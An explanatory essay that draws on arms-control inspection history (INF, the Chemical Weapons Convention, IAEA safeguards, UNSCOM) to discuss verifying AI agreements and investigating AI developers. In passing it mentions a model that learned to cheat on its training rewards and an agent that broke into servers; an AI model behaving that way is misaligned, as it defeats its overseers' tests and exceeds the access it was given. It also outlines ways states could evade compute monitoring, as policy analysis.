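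The first 24 American inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but could never enter the plant. They weighed and measured any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and later X-rayed the railcars. They had to detect a 20-centimetre difference between the second stages of the SS-20 (2.87 metres long) and the SS-25 (3.07 metres). Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and look inside. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had once made motors for the banned Pershing II missile. They had much less to look for, but the arrangement let each side monitor one of the other's plants.

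The system worked well for the weapons on the lists. By May 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. It was weaker where a list was incomplete. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a banned type of missile, which the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty. Inspectors had not had the right to visit them.

The inspection rights also ran out in 2001, so when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia denied the charge, and the treaty ended in 2019.

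### Rehearsals at secret sites

The size rule did not work for chemical weapons, because a drum of nerve agent fits in almost any room. Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation at the Geneva negotiations, warned in *Inspections on Request* that another government might ask to inspect a military command complex or a nuclear missile plant. Britain had just held six practice challenge inspections at government sites. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, they were meant to test whether a site could show that it was complying and still protect its secrets.

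The early rehearsals went badly. The hosts granted access little by little, and inspectors who had argued for hours to get into a building sometimes found it empty. This made them more suspicious, and they demanded more access.

At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose any 20 percent of the storage bunkers, then asked them to wait while staff covered the sensitive parts of the contents. The inspectors checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that made components for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to a fifth of them. The inspection team included a nuclear scientist but still could not work out what the building was for.

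When inspectors have a free choice of zones, the hosts cannot predict which ones they will pick. This is better at deterring a state that would need many bunkers to cheat, or one that can't accept even a small risk of exposure. If a state hid its weapons in a single bunker, inspectors who chose 20 percent of the zones would miss them four times out of five. Cooper therefore went too far in thinking that the unpredictability practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones.

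*Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported that by March 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had also held mock inspections of chemical plants, partly to get private companies used to them. Canada held a trial inspection at a pharmaceutical plant in Quebec and studied the effect on confidential business information. France held one at an army ammunition depot. A list of negotiating papers in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* includes 1991 reports on two joint German and British rehearsals and on British trials at civil chemical plants. EER Systems analysed more than 40 national trials for the American arms control agency.

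Britain later concluded that no building was so sensitive that it had to stay completely closed. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a British official also advises hosts not to be too helpful, because inspectors in the trials felt they were being steered when hosts were. All the trials were limited by their small teams of about ten inspectors. Tucker's workshop considered a hypothetical 700-acre chemical complex that would need 30 inspectors, and found that a team that size might have trouble getting enough seats on a plane.

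### A challenge inspection by the clock

The negotiators wrote many of these methods into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) sets a deadline for nearly every step of a challenge inspection.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
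| 12 hours after landing | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The state brings the team to the perimeter, and inspectors start watching the exits |
| 108 hours | The state gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors leave, unless the state agrees to an extension |
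| 72 hours after they return to base | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

The perimeter is the line around the area that the accusing state wants inspectors to see. If the host objects to it, the host must propose a larger perimeter that includes the whole requested area. The larger perimeter keeps inspectors further from the buildings while the two sides negotiate, for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the host must give inspectors access to the area inside the original one.

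During this time, inspectors can take air, soil and waste samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, and they can check vehicles leaving the site. These checks would make it hard for a guilty state to remove a lorry full of shells. It could still smuggle out a sample or some papers, because inspectors may not search people or their private cars.

Before access begins, the hosts brief the team on the site and point out what they consider sensitive. The inspectors draw up a plan of what they want to see, and the two sides negotiate. Under managed access, the hosts may put papers away, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. They can also have the inspectors choose at random a share of the buildings or rooms to inspect, as at the British sites, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector.

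The host must still give as much access as it can, and may not use secrecy to hide a violation. If it keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the area contains nothing relevant. For example, if a room contains a secret radar, the host might lift part of the cover to show that the object is not a chemical tank, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

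No one can force entry if the host offers no access. But the inspectors must report how much access they got and how far it allowed them to do their job, so a refusal becomes one of their findings. The host can ask the inspectorate to remove confidential information from the draft report, but the inspectorate decides whether to. AI developers have usually kept that decision for themselves.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so only rehearsals have tested these rules.

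### Routine inspections of industry

Inspectors have had much more practice at ordinary chemical plants. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Governments must declare plants that handle chemicals on any of three lists, which range from nerve agents to common industrial ingredients. They must also declare many sites that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the deadline for the past year's figures as 90 days after the year ends.

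For the less dangerous plants, inspectors give 120 hours' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. Each year, a country can receive at most three of these inspections plus 5 percent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a total of 20. A country with 200 such sites would get at most 13. For years the OPCW planned 241 industrial inspections annually, but it cut the number during the pandemic and planned 200 for 2025. OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) says the organization still visits both military and industrial sites.

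The early inspections showed how much a host can obstruct inspectors without refusing an inspection. According to Smithson, when inspectors brought the wrong plug adapter to an American site, officials would not lend them the right one or let them buy it, because it would not have been approved equipment. Two years after the convention took effect, the United States still had not declared its chemical industry, and other governments threatened to stop inspections in their own countries until it did.

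Routine visits keep inspectors in practice. The OPCW has to choose its challenge inspectors from its routine staff, so it has trained people ready if a state ever requests a challenge inspection. An AI body could do the same by giving its investigators regular checks between major incidents.

### Correct and complete declarations

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires all but five of its members to go without nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. These are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with each plant's records, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal between visits.

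These checks show whether a declaration is correct, meaning that everything on it is where the state says it is. Checking that it is also complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out, is much harder, because inspectors would have to know about places that nobody has told them about.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities because their designers had concentrated on declared ones. The worst case was Iraq, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in order while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there.

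After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team at Fallujah photographed trucks driving away with equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The inspectors eventually uncovered a large enrichment programme, but only with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

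North Korea soon tested the reformed inspectorate. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its equivalent of a challenge inspection, at both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council in April, but inspectors never got into the two sites.

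The inspectors compared North Korea's declaration with physical traces that the country could not alter, and found good evidence that the declaration was false. But they could not find out how much plutonium was missing without the access that North Korea refused.

South Africa gave inspectors far more help. In March 1993 it disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It opened former weapons sites and years of operating records to the inspectors, who compared the records with the amount of enriched uranium still in stock. They found no sign that anything was missing, though even with this access they could not prove that the declaration was complete.

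In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already visiting. They can also take environmental samples. The state can use managed access to protect commercial secrets.

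The protocol is in force in about 140 states. Baker points out that inspectors look into suspect sites much more often under the protocol than under the older agreements. A special inspection is almost an accusation, as North Korea's reaction showed, while inspectors can visit under the protocol just to ask a routine question about an unfamiliar building.

Inspectors still depend on others to tell them where to look. National intelligence agencies pass on tips. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that did not provide for inspections.

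### Conditions that AI shares and lacks

All three regimes start from a declaration by the inspected side, settle the rules of access before inspectors arrive, and have permanent staff. The United States set up its inspection agency more than four months before the INF Treaty took effect, and the agency rehearsed that spring. It began with 40 people, and more than 230 inspections took place in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

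An AI developer could make a similar declaration by listing its data centres, its large training runs and every model it uses internally. Baker thinks inspecting data centres need not raise worse secrecy problems than those governments accepted for nuclear sites, since the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. But this depends on developing ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them.

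Inspectors can count chips, but they can't count model weights in the same way, because weights can be sent over a network and copied any number of times. Inspectors at a data centre's gate would therefore learn little about the weights, and no measurement would distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one as clearly as a 20-centimetre difference distinguished two missiles.

Managed access would also need changes for AI inspections. When a chemical plant logs off its computers, inspectors lose little, because they can still learn what the plant makes from samples and pipework. In an AI inspection, the computers hold nearly all the evidence, so the host would have to hide particular data and leave the rest readable. The host's duty to offer other proof when it withholds something would be easier to adapt. For example, a developer that withheld a customer's transcript could let inspectors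 run an agreed search on it and see only whether the search had found an attack.

AI investigators already have to check whether their records are complete. At OpenAI, they found the gaps in their first transcripts by comparing them with the agents' message board, much as the IAEA checked North Korea's declaration against its own samples. Such a check needs a second record that the developer did not select. Where none exists, employees who report what they have seen could provide some of the information that defectors provided in arms control.

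Reciprocity is harder to reproduce. Each superpower opened its bases partly to see inside the other's, but a developer that admits a government inspector gets nothing similar in return. However, a government can enforce its rights over companies on its territory in court, whereas states can simply stop inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted American inspections of its long-range nuclear forces in August 2022 and suspended the treaty that provided for them six months later.

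Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can quickly strengthen when they have the political will. Speed would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because developers could release many new models in the six years the IAEA took to adopt its protocol after the discoveries in Iraq. The founders of an AI inspectorate should therefore let it expand the list of what companies must declare without waiting for a new law or treaty.

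## What an inspection can prove, and checking AI agreements between states

Inspectors at a large data centre can't examine every computer, so they have to check a sample. If they choose the sample at random, a formula gives their chance of finding a violation. A second calculation shows how high that chance must be for a cheater to expect to lose more than it gains. Both calculations apply to proposed agreements to limit AI training, under which governments would check each other's data centres much as they once checked missile bases.

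### What a random sample can find

Suppose a site has *N* items, of which *d* break the rule, and inspectors check *n* of them at random. Their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no violations.

If an operator uses 10 of a data centre's 1,000 racks (cabinets of computers) for forbidden work, inspectors who check 100 racks have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95 percent chance, they have to check about 260. They would need only 29 checks for that 95 percent chance if the operator misused 100 racks, but 950 if it misused one.

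The operator can also make detection less likely by using a bigger site. If the 10 racks stood among 10,000, inspectors would need to check nearly 2,600 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Random checks therefore work best against violations that take up a large share of a site, as a frontier training run often would.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognise a violation whenever they check a misused rack. But a rack looks the same whatever program it runs, and the operator can switch programs before the inspectors reach it. If they recognised only half of the misused racks they checked, their chance of detecting a violation with 100 checks would fall from 65 to about 40 percent. To do better, they would need reliable records of what each rack was running before they arrived.

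The formula also doesn't cover undeclared sites, because their racks are not among the *N* and cannot be sampled. Inspectors could check all 1,000 racks at the declared site, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the government has another site, which is roughly how they missed Iraq's weapons programme. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof, because one misused rack is enough to prove a violation, but inspectors can't prove that a country has committed none, however many clean racks they find.

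### When the risk of detection deters

Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of finding a violation in order to deter one. In the simplest version of what game theorists call an inspection game, a government that cheats gains *g* if inspectors miss it and loses *c* if they catch it. A government that complies gains and loses nothing. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *c* on average. This is below zero when

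*p* > *g* / (*g* + *c*).

Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to a government, in any unit, and it would lose 30 if caught. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent. Inspectors would reach it by checking about 30 racks at the data centre with 10 misused racks.

The weakest assumption in this game is that punishment follows detection. Suppose other governments punish only half of the violations inspectors find, and an unpunished violator keeps its gain. The chance of detection then has to exceed 50 percent to deter the same government. If the run were worth 30 instead of 10, no inspection system could deter it, because the chance of detection would have to exceed 100 percent. Detection did not bring compliance in North Korea, which kept inspectors out of its suspect sites even after they found evidence of a false declaration.

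The game also assumes that a violator loses its gain when caught. But a government that has finished training a model can copy the weights and keep them, whatever the inspectors report. It then gets both the gain and the punishment, so the threshold rises to *g*/*c*, or 33 percent in the example. If the gain is at least as large as the punishment, even certain detection does not deter. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore argues that monitors must be able to detect a forbidden training run while it is under way.

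False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make compliance less rewarding. If a compliant government still faced a 10 percent risk of punishment, the threshold in the original example would rise from 25 to 32.5 percent.

Nobody can measure *g* and *c* precisely, so negotiators can't use the formula to settle the number of inspections. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

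### What inspectors could check

Most proposed AI agreements would limit the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model, or require governments to declare training runs above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats such limits as a stand-in for a better rule, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write one. Inspectors could check a limit in several ways, but each misses some kind of cheating.

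| Check | What it can show | Cheating it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | The listed chips are there | Chips that were never on the list, and forbidden work on listed ones |
| Measuring a chip's location remotely | A registered chip is near where its owner says | What the chip is computing, and unregistered chips |
| Measuring power use | Roughly how much computing a site does | Forbidden work that replaces permitted work of the same size |
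| Checking declared training runs | A model came from the stated code and data | Runs that nobody declared |
| Testing finished models | What a model does in the tests | Models the developer withholds, and abilities a model hides or gains later |

A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a request that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The timing would mislead inspectors if somebody extracted the chip's secret key and used it to reply from another machine.

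These checks are more useful together. Inspectors can use the number of chips and the power they draw to estimate how much computing a site did in a month. The declared work should add up to about the same total. If it accounts for only 80 percent, the operator has to explain the rest.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the cooperation they need. A government can use five on its own: satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, need the suspected country's permission. The last two depend on features built into chips. The paper also suggests ways to defeat each of the first five methods. For example, a violator could put its data centre inside a power plant to disguise the electricity it uses,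 or buy chips through shell companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of verification to make such evasion harder. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices that intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance by itself. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

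Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong system, but only if they fail independently. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 66 percent chance. But a government that gave the work to a small, loyal team would weaken all three at once, and the combined chance could be much closer to 30 percent.

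Baker, whose earlier study drew lessons from nuclear arms control, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, although an undetected violation would not appear in the record. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

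### Data centres that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus on preventing misuse at monitored sites and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

A site's size is measured here by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would match its computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt cut-off is thin. It comes mainly from one program for classifying satellite images,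 which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than this program.

Whether small hidden sites matter depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The proposals that would ban training above a fixed size put the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. An H100 can sustain roughly 400 trillion operations a second during training. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in about a month, while 10,000 would take nearly eight years to reach the higher one. Satellites could therefore help to police the higher limit, but a government could break the lower one within weeks at a site that satellites would probably miss.

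Deliberate hiding makes the search harder. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a violator could build underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records narrow the possibilities somewhat. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to hide, but an owner could spread them over many smaller sites.

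The most promising answer is to track each new chip from the factory. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If every new chip were tracked to a monitored data centre, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began. A hidden stock would also lose value, because chips go out of date within a few years and a developer has to keep buying new ones to stay competitive, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

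### Confirming a fact without revealing the data

A developer may be willing to prove that a training run stayed within a limit but unwilling to show a foreign inspector its code, data or weights. Researchers have proposed a way to prove compliance without showing the inspector any of these.

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a hash of each copy, and hashes of the code and data. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the files, but they would expose any later change.
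2. After training, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. A sealed computer that both sides have examined repeats the training for those intervals. It reports only whether each result matches the next saved copy.

The sampling formula applies here too. If the developer divided the run into 1,000 intervals and faked 10 of them, inspectors would have to repeat about 260 for a 95 percent chance of finding a fake, which would take roughly a quarter of the computing used in the original run. More extensive fraud would take much less computing to catch. But the method covers only the declared run, so inspectors still have to add up the site's total computing to look for undeclared runs.

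The same computation can give slightly different results when repeated, so inspectors must tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat could exploit. A developer might also design code or data to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. Both governments must also trust the sealed computer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to judge from the recording whether the work was permitted.

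A zero-knowledge proof would spare inspectors from having to repeat the training. It is a mathematical procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true, for instance that a program produced a certain result, without revealing anything else. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for large training runs. Daley adds that the proof limits only what the procedure itself reveals. A rival could still combine a long series of approvals with satellite images, power records and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule.

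None of these methods is ready to use against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and consider whistleblower programmes and interviews closer to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Amodo, which builds verification tools and so has an interest in demand for them, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the tools are still under construction, and asks governments and companies which claims they most want to verify.

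### Whether a limit on computing can last

Some researchers doubt that arms control methods will work for AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Under the INF Treaty, they could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no comparable measurement that would show whether an AI system will cause harm. They compare AI to biology, where the same equipment can serve medicine or weapons and is in private laboratories worldwide. Governments have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

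Belfield replies that training a model is a tangible process, even if the finished model may be intangible. If past trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. Fujimoto and Benz partly agree, since they suggest that inspectors could measure computing power in military AI.

This reply holds only while dangerous models need huge amounts of computing. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. Satellites would usually miss a training site that small, though they usually find one with 10,000 chips. Belfield concedes that large efficiency gains, or methods for training across many scattered sites, would weaken the case for the proposed institutions.

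A government might try to restrict research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors look for forbidden methods in the training runs at monitored sites. A violator who developed a method in secret might still want to use the monitored sites for the final run because they are larger, and inspectors could notice the method there. These inspections would miss a violator who did everything at secret sites.

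A model can also become more capable after training. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power to answer a question. A limit on training is therefore best understood as a warning system. Daley still defends such a limit for the near term because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

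The sceptics are right that a fixed limit would gradually lose its value. Governments could keep lowering it, but each reduction would add more sites to inspect, including some that satellites can't see. The replies to them are convincing for the largest training runs over the next few years, but much less so for what small groups may be able to train later.

Daley's larger worry is that solving one problem can make another worse. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating but also learn secrets, so the host gives them less data. Opponents of the agreement can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more access than the host will accept. Daley recommends joint technical tests before negotiators settle their positions. Scientists did this for nuclear testing, but it took two decades.

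### Who would carry out the inspections

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would acquire its powers in five stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test new models.
2. The institutes share their data and methods.
3. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies publish with independent findings, and tries out remote monitoring.
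5. Inspectors begin trial visits to the largest data centres.

At the last stage, inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with their monitoring features. This would limit what inspectors learned about the work run on that hardware. Belfield expects the process to be slow, since the IAEA took about 13 years after its founding to agree on its inspection model.

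A companion agreement would bar countries from buying advanced chips unless the agency had found them compliant. Violators would be more likely to be punished once detected, because chip-making countries could stop exporting to them. The agreement would do little to deter the United States or the other countries that control the chip supply.

Belfield thought such an agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. It would be easier to negotiate, but its inspectors could not enter data centres in one of the two leading AI countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores cooperation between the two countries instead. It discusses human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure, but concludes that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing.

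The United States and China are still far from inspecting each other. In September 2026 their officials discussed an emergency channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. That promise would be even harder to verify than a limit on training, because inspectors could count server racks but would have no list of military decisions to sample from.

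The United Nations has moved towards outside checks, though not yet towards an inspectorate. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on the work of its scientific advisers, concludes that developers' self-reports can't replace external verification. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, calling on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

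*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's own news service that allAfrica republished, described the appeal more cautiously, as a call to "begin discussions". The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risks, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Many countries would start from almost nothing. By the UN's figures, low-income countries have six teams that can respond to AI incidents, compared with about 500 in high-income countries.

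## Why developers resist outside inspection

AI developers' objections to outside inspection concern what inspectors would see, who else might learn it and what would happen to the findings. Developers seldom argue against all inspection, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators.

### Trade secrets in the safety evidence

When Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage AI development in Europe. The objection depends on inspectors being unable to judge a model's safety without learning things a rival would pay for, which is often the case. A person who knew about past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual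 property.

Inspecting training would expose the most information that developers want to keep from rivals. To find out why a model learned to cheat, an investigator has to examine how the developer rewarded it, and developers compete on such methods. A rival would learn much less from a log of which servers an agent broke into.

Inspectors can see more than they publish, and managed access lets the inspected company shield information the inspectors don't need. But when the reason for a conclusion is secret, readers have to trust the inspector. Companies may also call information a trade secret because it is embarrassing.

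Staff can leak a company's secrets even without inspectors. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. One AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to a group that had campaigned for it to publish details of its internal reporting channels. An inspector whom employees trusted might reduce the risk of leaks, because a worried engineer could go to someone with a duty of confidentiality instead of to a journalist.

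### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops a more general version of this objection for states. Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreement, yet governments seldom agree. Fear of cheating only partly explains this, since a government could prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. Governments also worry about what else the inspectors would learn.

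In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build weapons and another monitors it. Monitoring has to give a high enough chance of detection to deter cheating. Call this minimum *m*. It rises if the weapons are quick to build or would greatly change the balance of power. But more monitoring also reveals more about the state's defences. Beyond some level, *M*, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if

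*m* ≤ *M*.

Suppose a government will cheat unless it faces at least a 25 percent risk of detection. If inspectors can create that risk by visiting a few isolated factories, an agreement can work. If they can create only a 15 percent risk before they start learning how to attack the country, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, even though both would gain from an agreement.

Whether the two states can agree depends largely on "colocated" secrets, which are in the same places as the evidence inspectors need. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection exposed no such secrets, the states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat.

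Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could watch in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that the INF Treaty's inspections would barely affect the balance of power. People who guard secrets may therefore exaggerate the value of those secrets, and managers of an AI company could do the same.

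The trade-off applies to a company when its inspectors might pass what they learn to someone who can exploit it. An inspector might come from a rival state, for example, or later join a competitor. A domestic investigator that builds no AI models poses less risk, particularly if the company can sue it for a leak. In the model behind this trade-off, either side can also refuse an agreement, whereas a company cannot refuse a law without leaving the market. The trade-off therefore explains why developers bargain so hard over voluntary inspections, but it is less of a limit on what a legislature can require.

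How much an inspection exposes a developer's secrets depends on what is being investigated. METR can study incidents at Anthropic without seeing the model's architecture, but in an inquiry into training, the same files would contain both the evidence and the secrets. Methods for confirming facts without revealing data might eventually let investigators get the evidence without seeing the secrets.

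### The UN inspectors in Iraq

In principle, a neutral inspector avoids the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the inspected side has complied. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq, is a difficult test of this idea.

Iraq's weapons secrets were unusually hard to separate from secrets about Saddam Hussein's security. The organisation that hid the weapons also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to contain a weapons programme. The United States, meanwhile, was trying to help Iraqis overthrow the regime. According to Coe and Vaynman, nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites where the two kinds of secrets were hard to separate.

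In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for the previous month's air strikes. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that officials replied that the United States had intercepted coded Iraqi radio messages at UNSCOM's request, given UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They blamed Iraq for having the same institutions guard both the weapons and the regime.

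A second disclosure, in March 1999, was harder to excuse. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence had placed agents and equipment in the UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The UN secretary-general and UNSCOM's current and former heads denied knowing about it.

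Vest and Madsen (1999) thought the revelations had ended UNSCOM, though they noted that the first accounts disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how. Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring in October, before any of these reports appeared, so the scandal probably did more to prevent UNSCOM's return than to cause its departure.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its refusal to open sensitive sites as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that this misreading contributed to the war of 2003. The spying thus harmed more than the regime, because it gave Iraq an innocent reason to refuse inspectors, and outsiders could not tell whether Iraq was refusing for that reason or to hide weapons.

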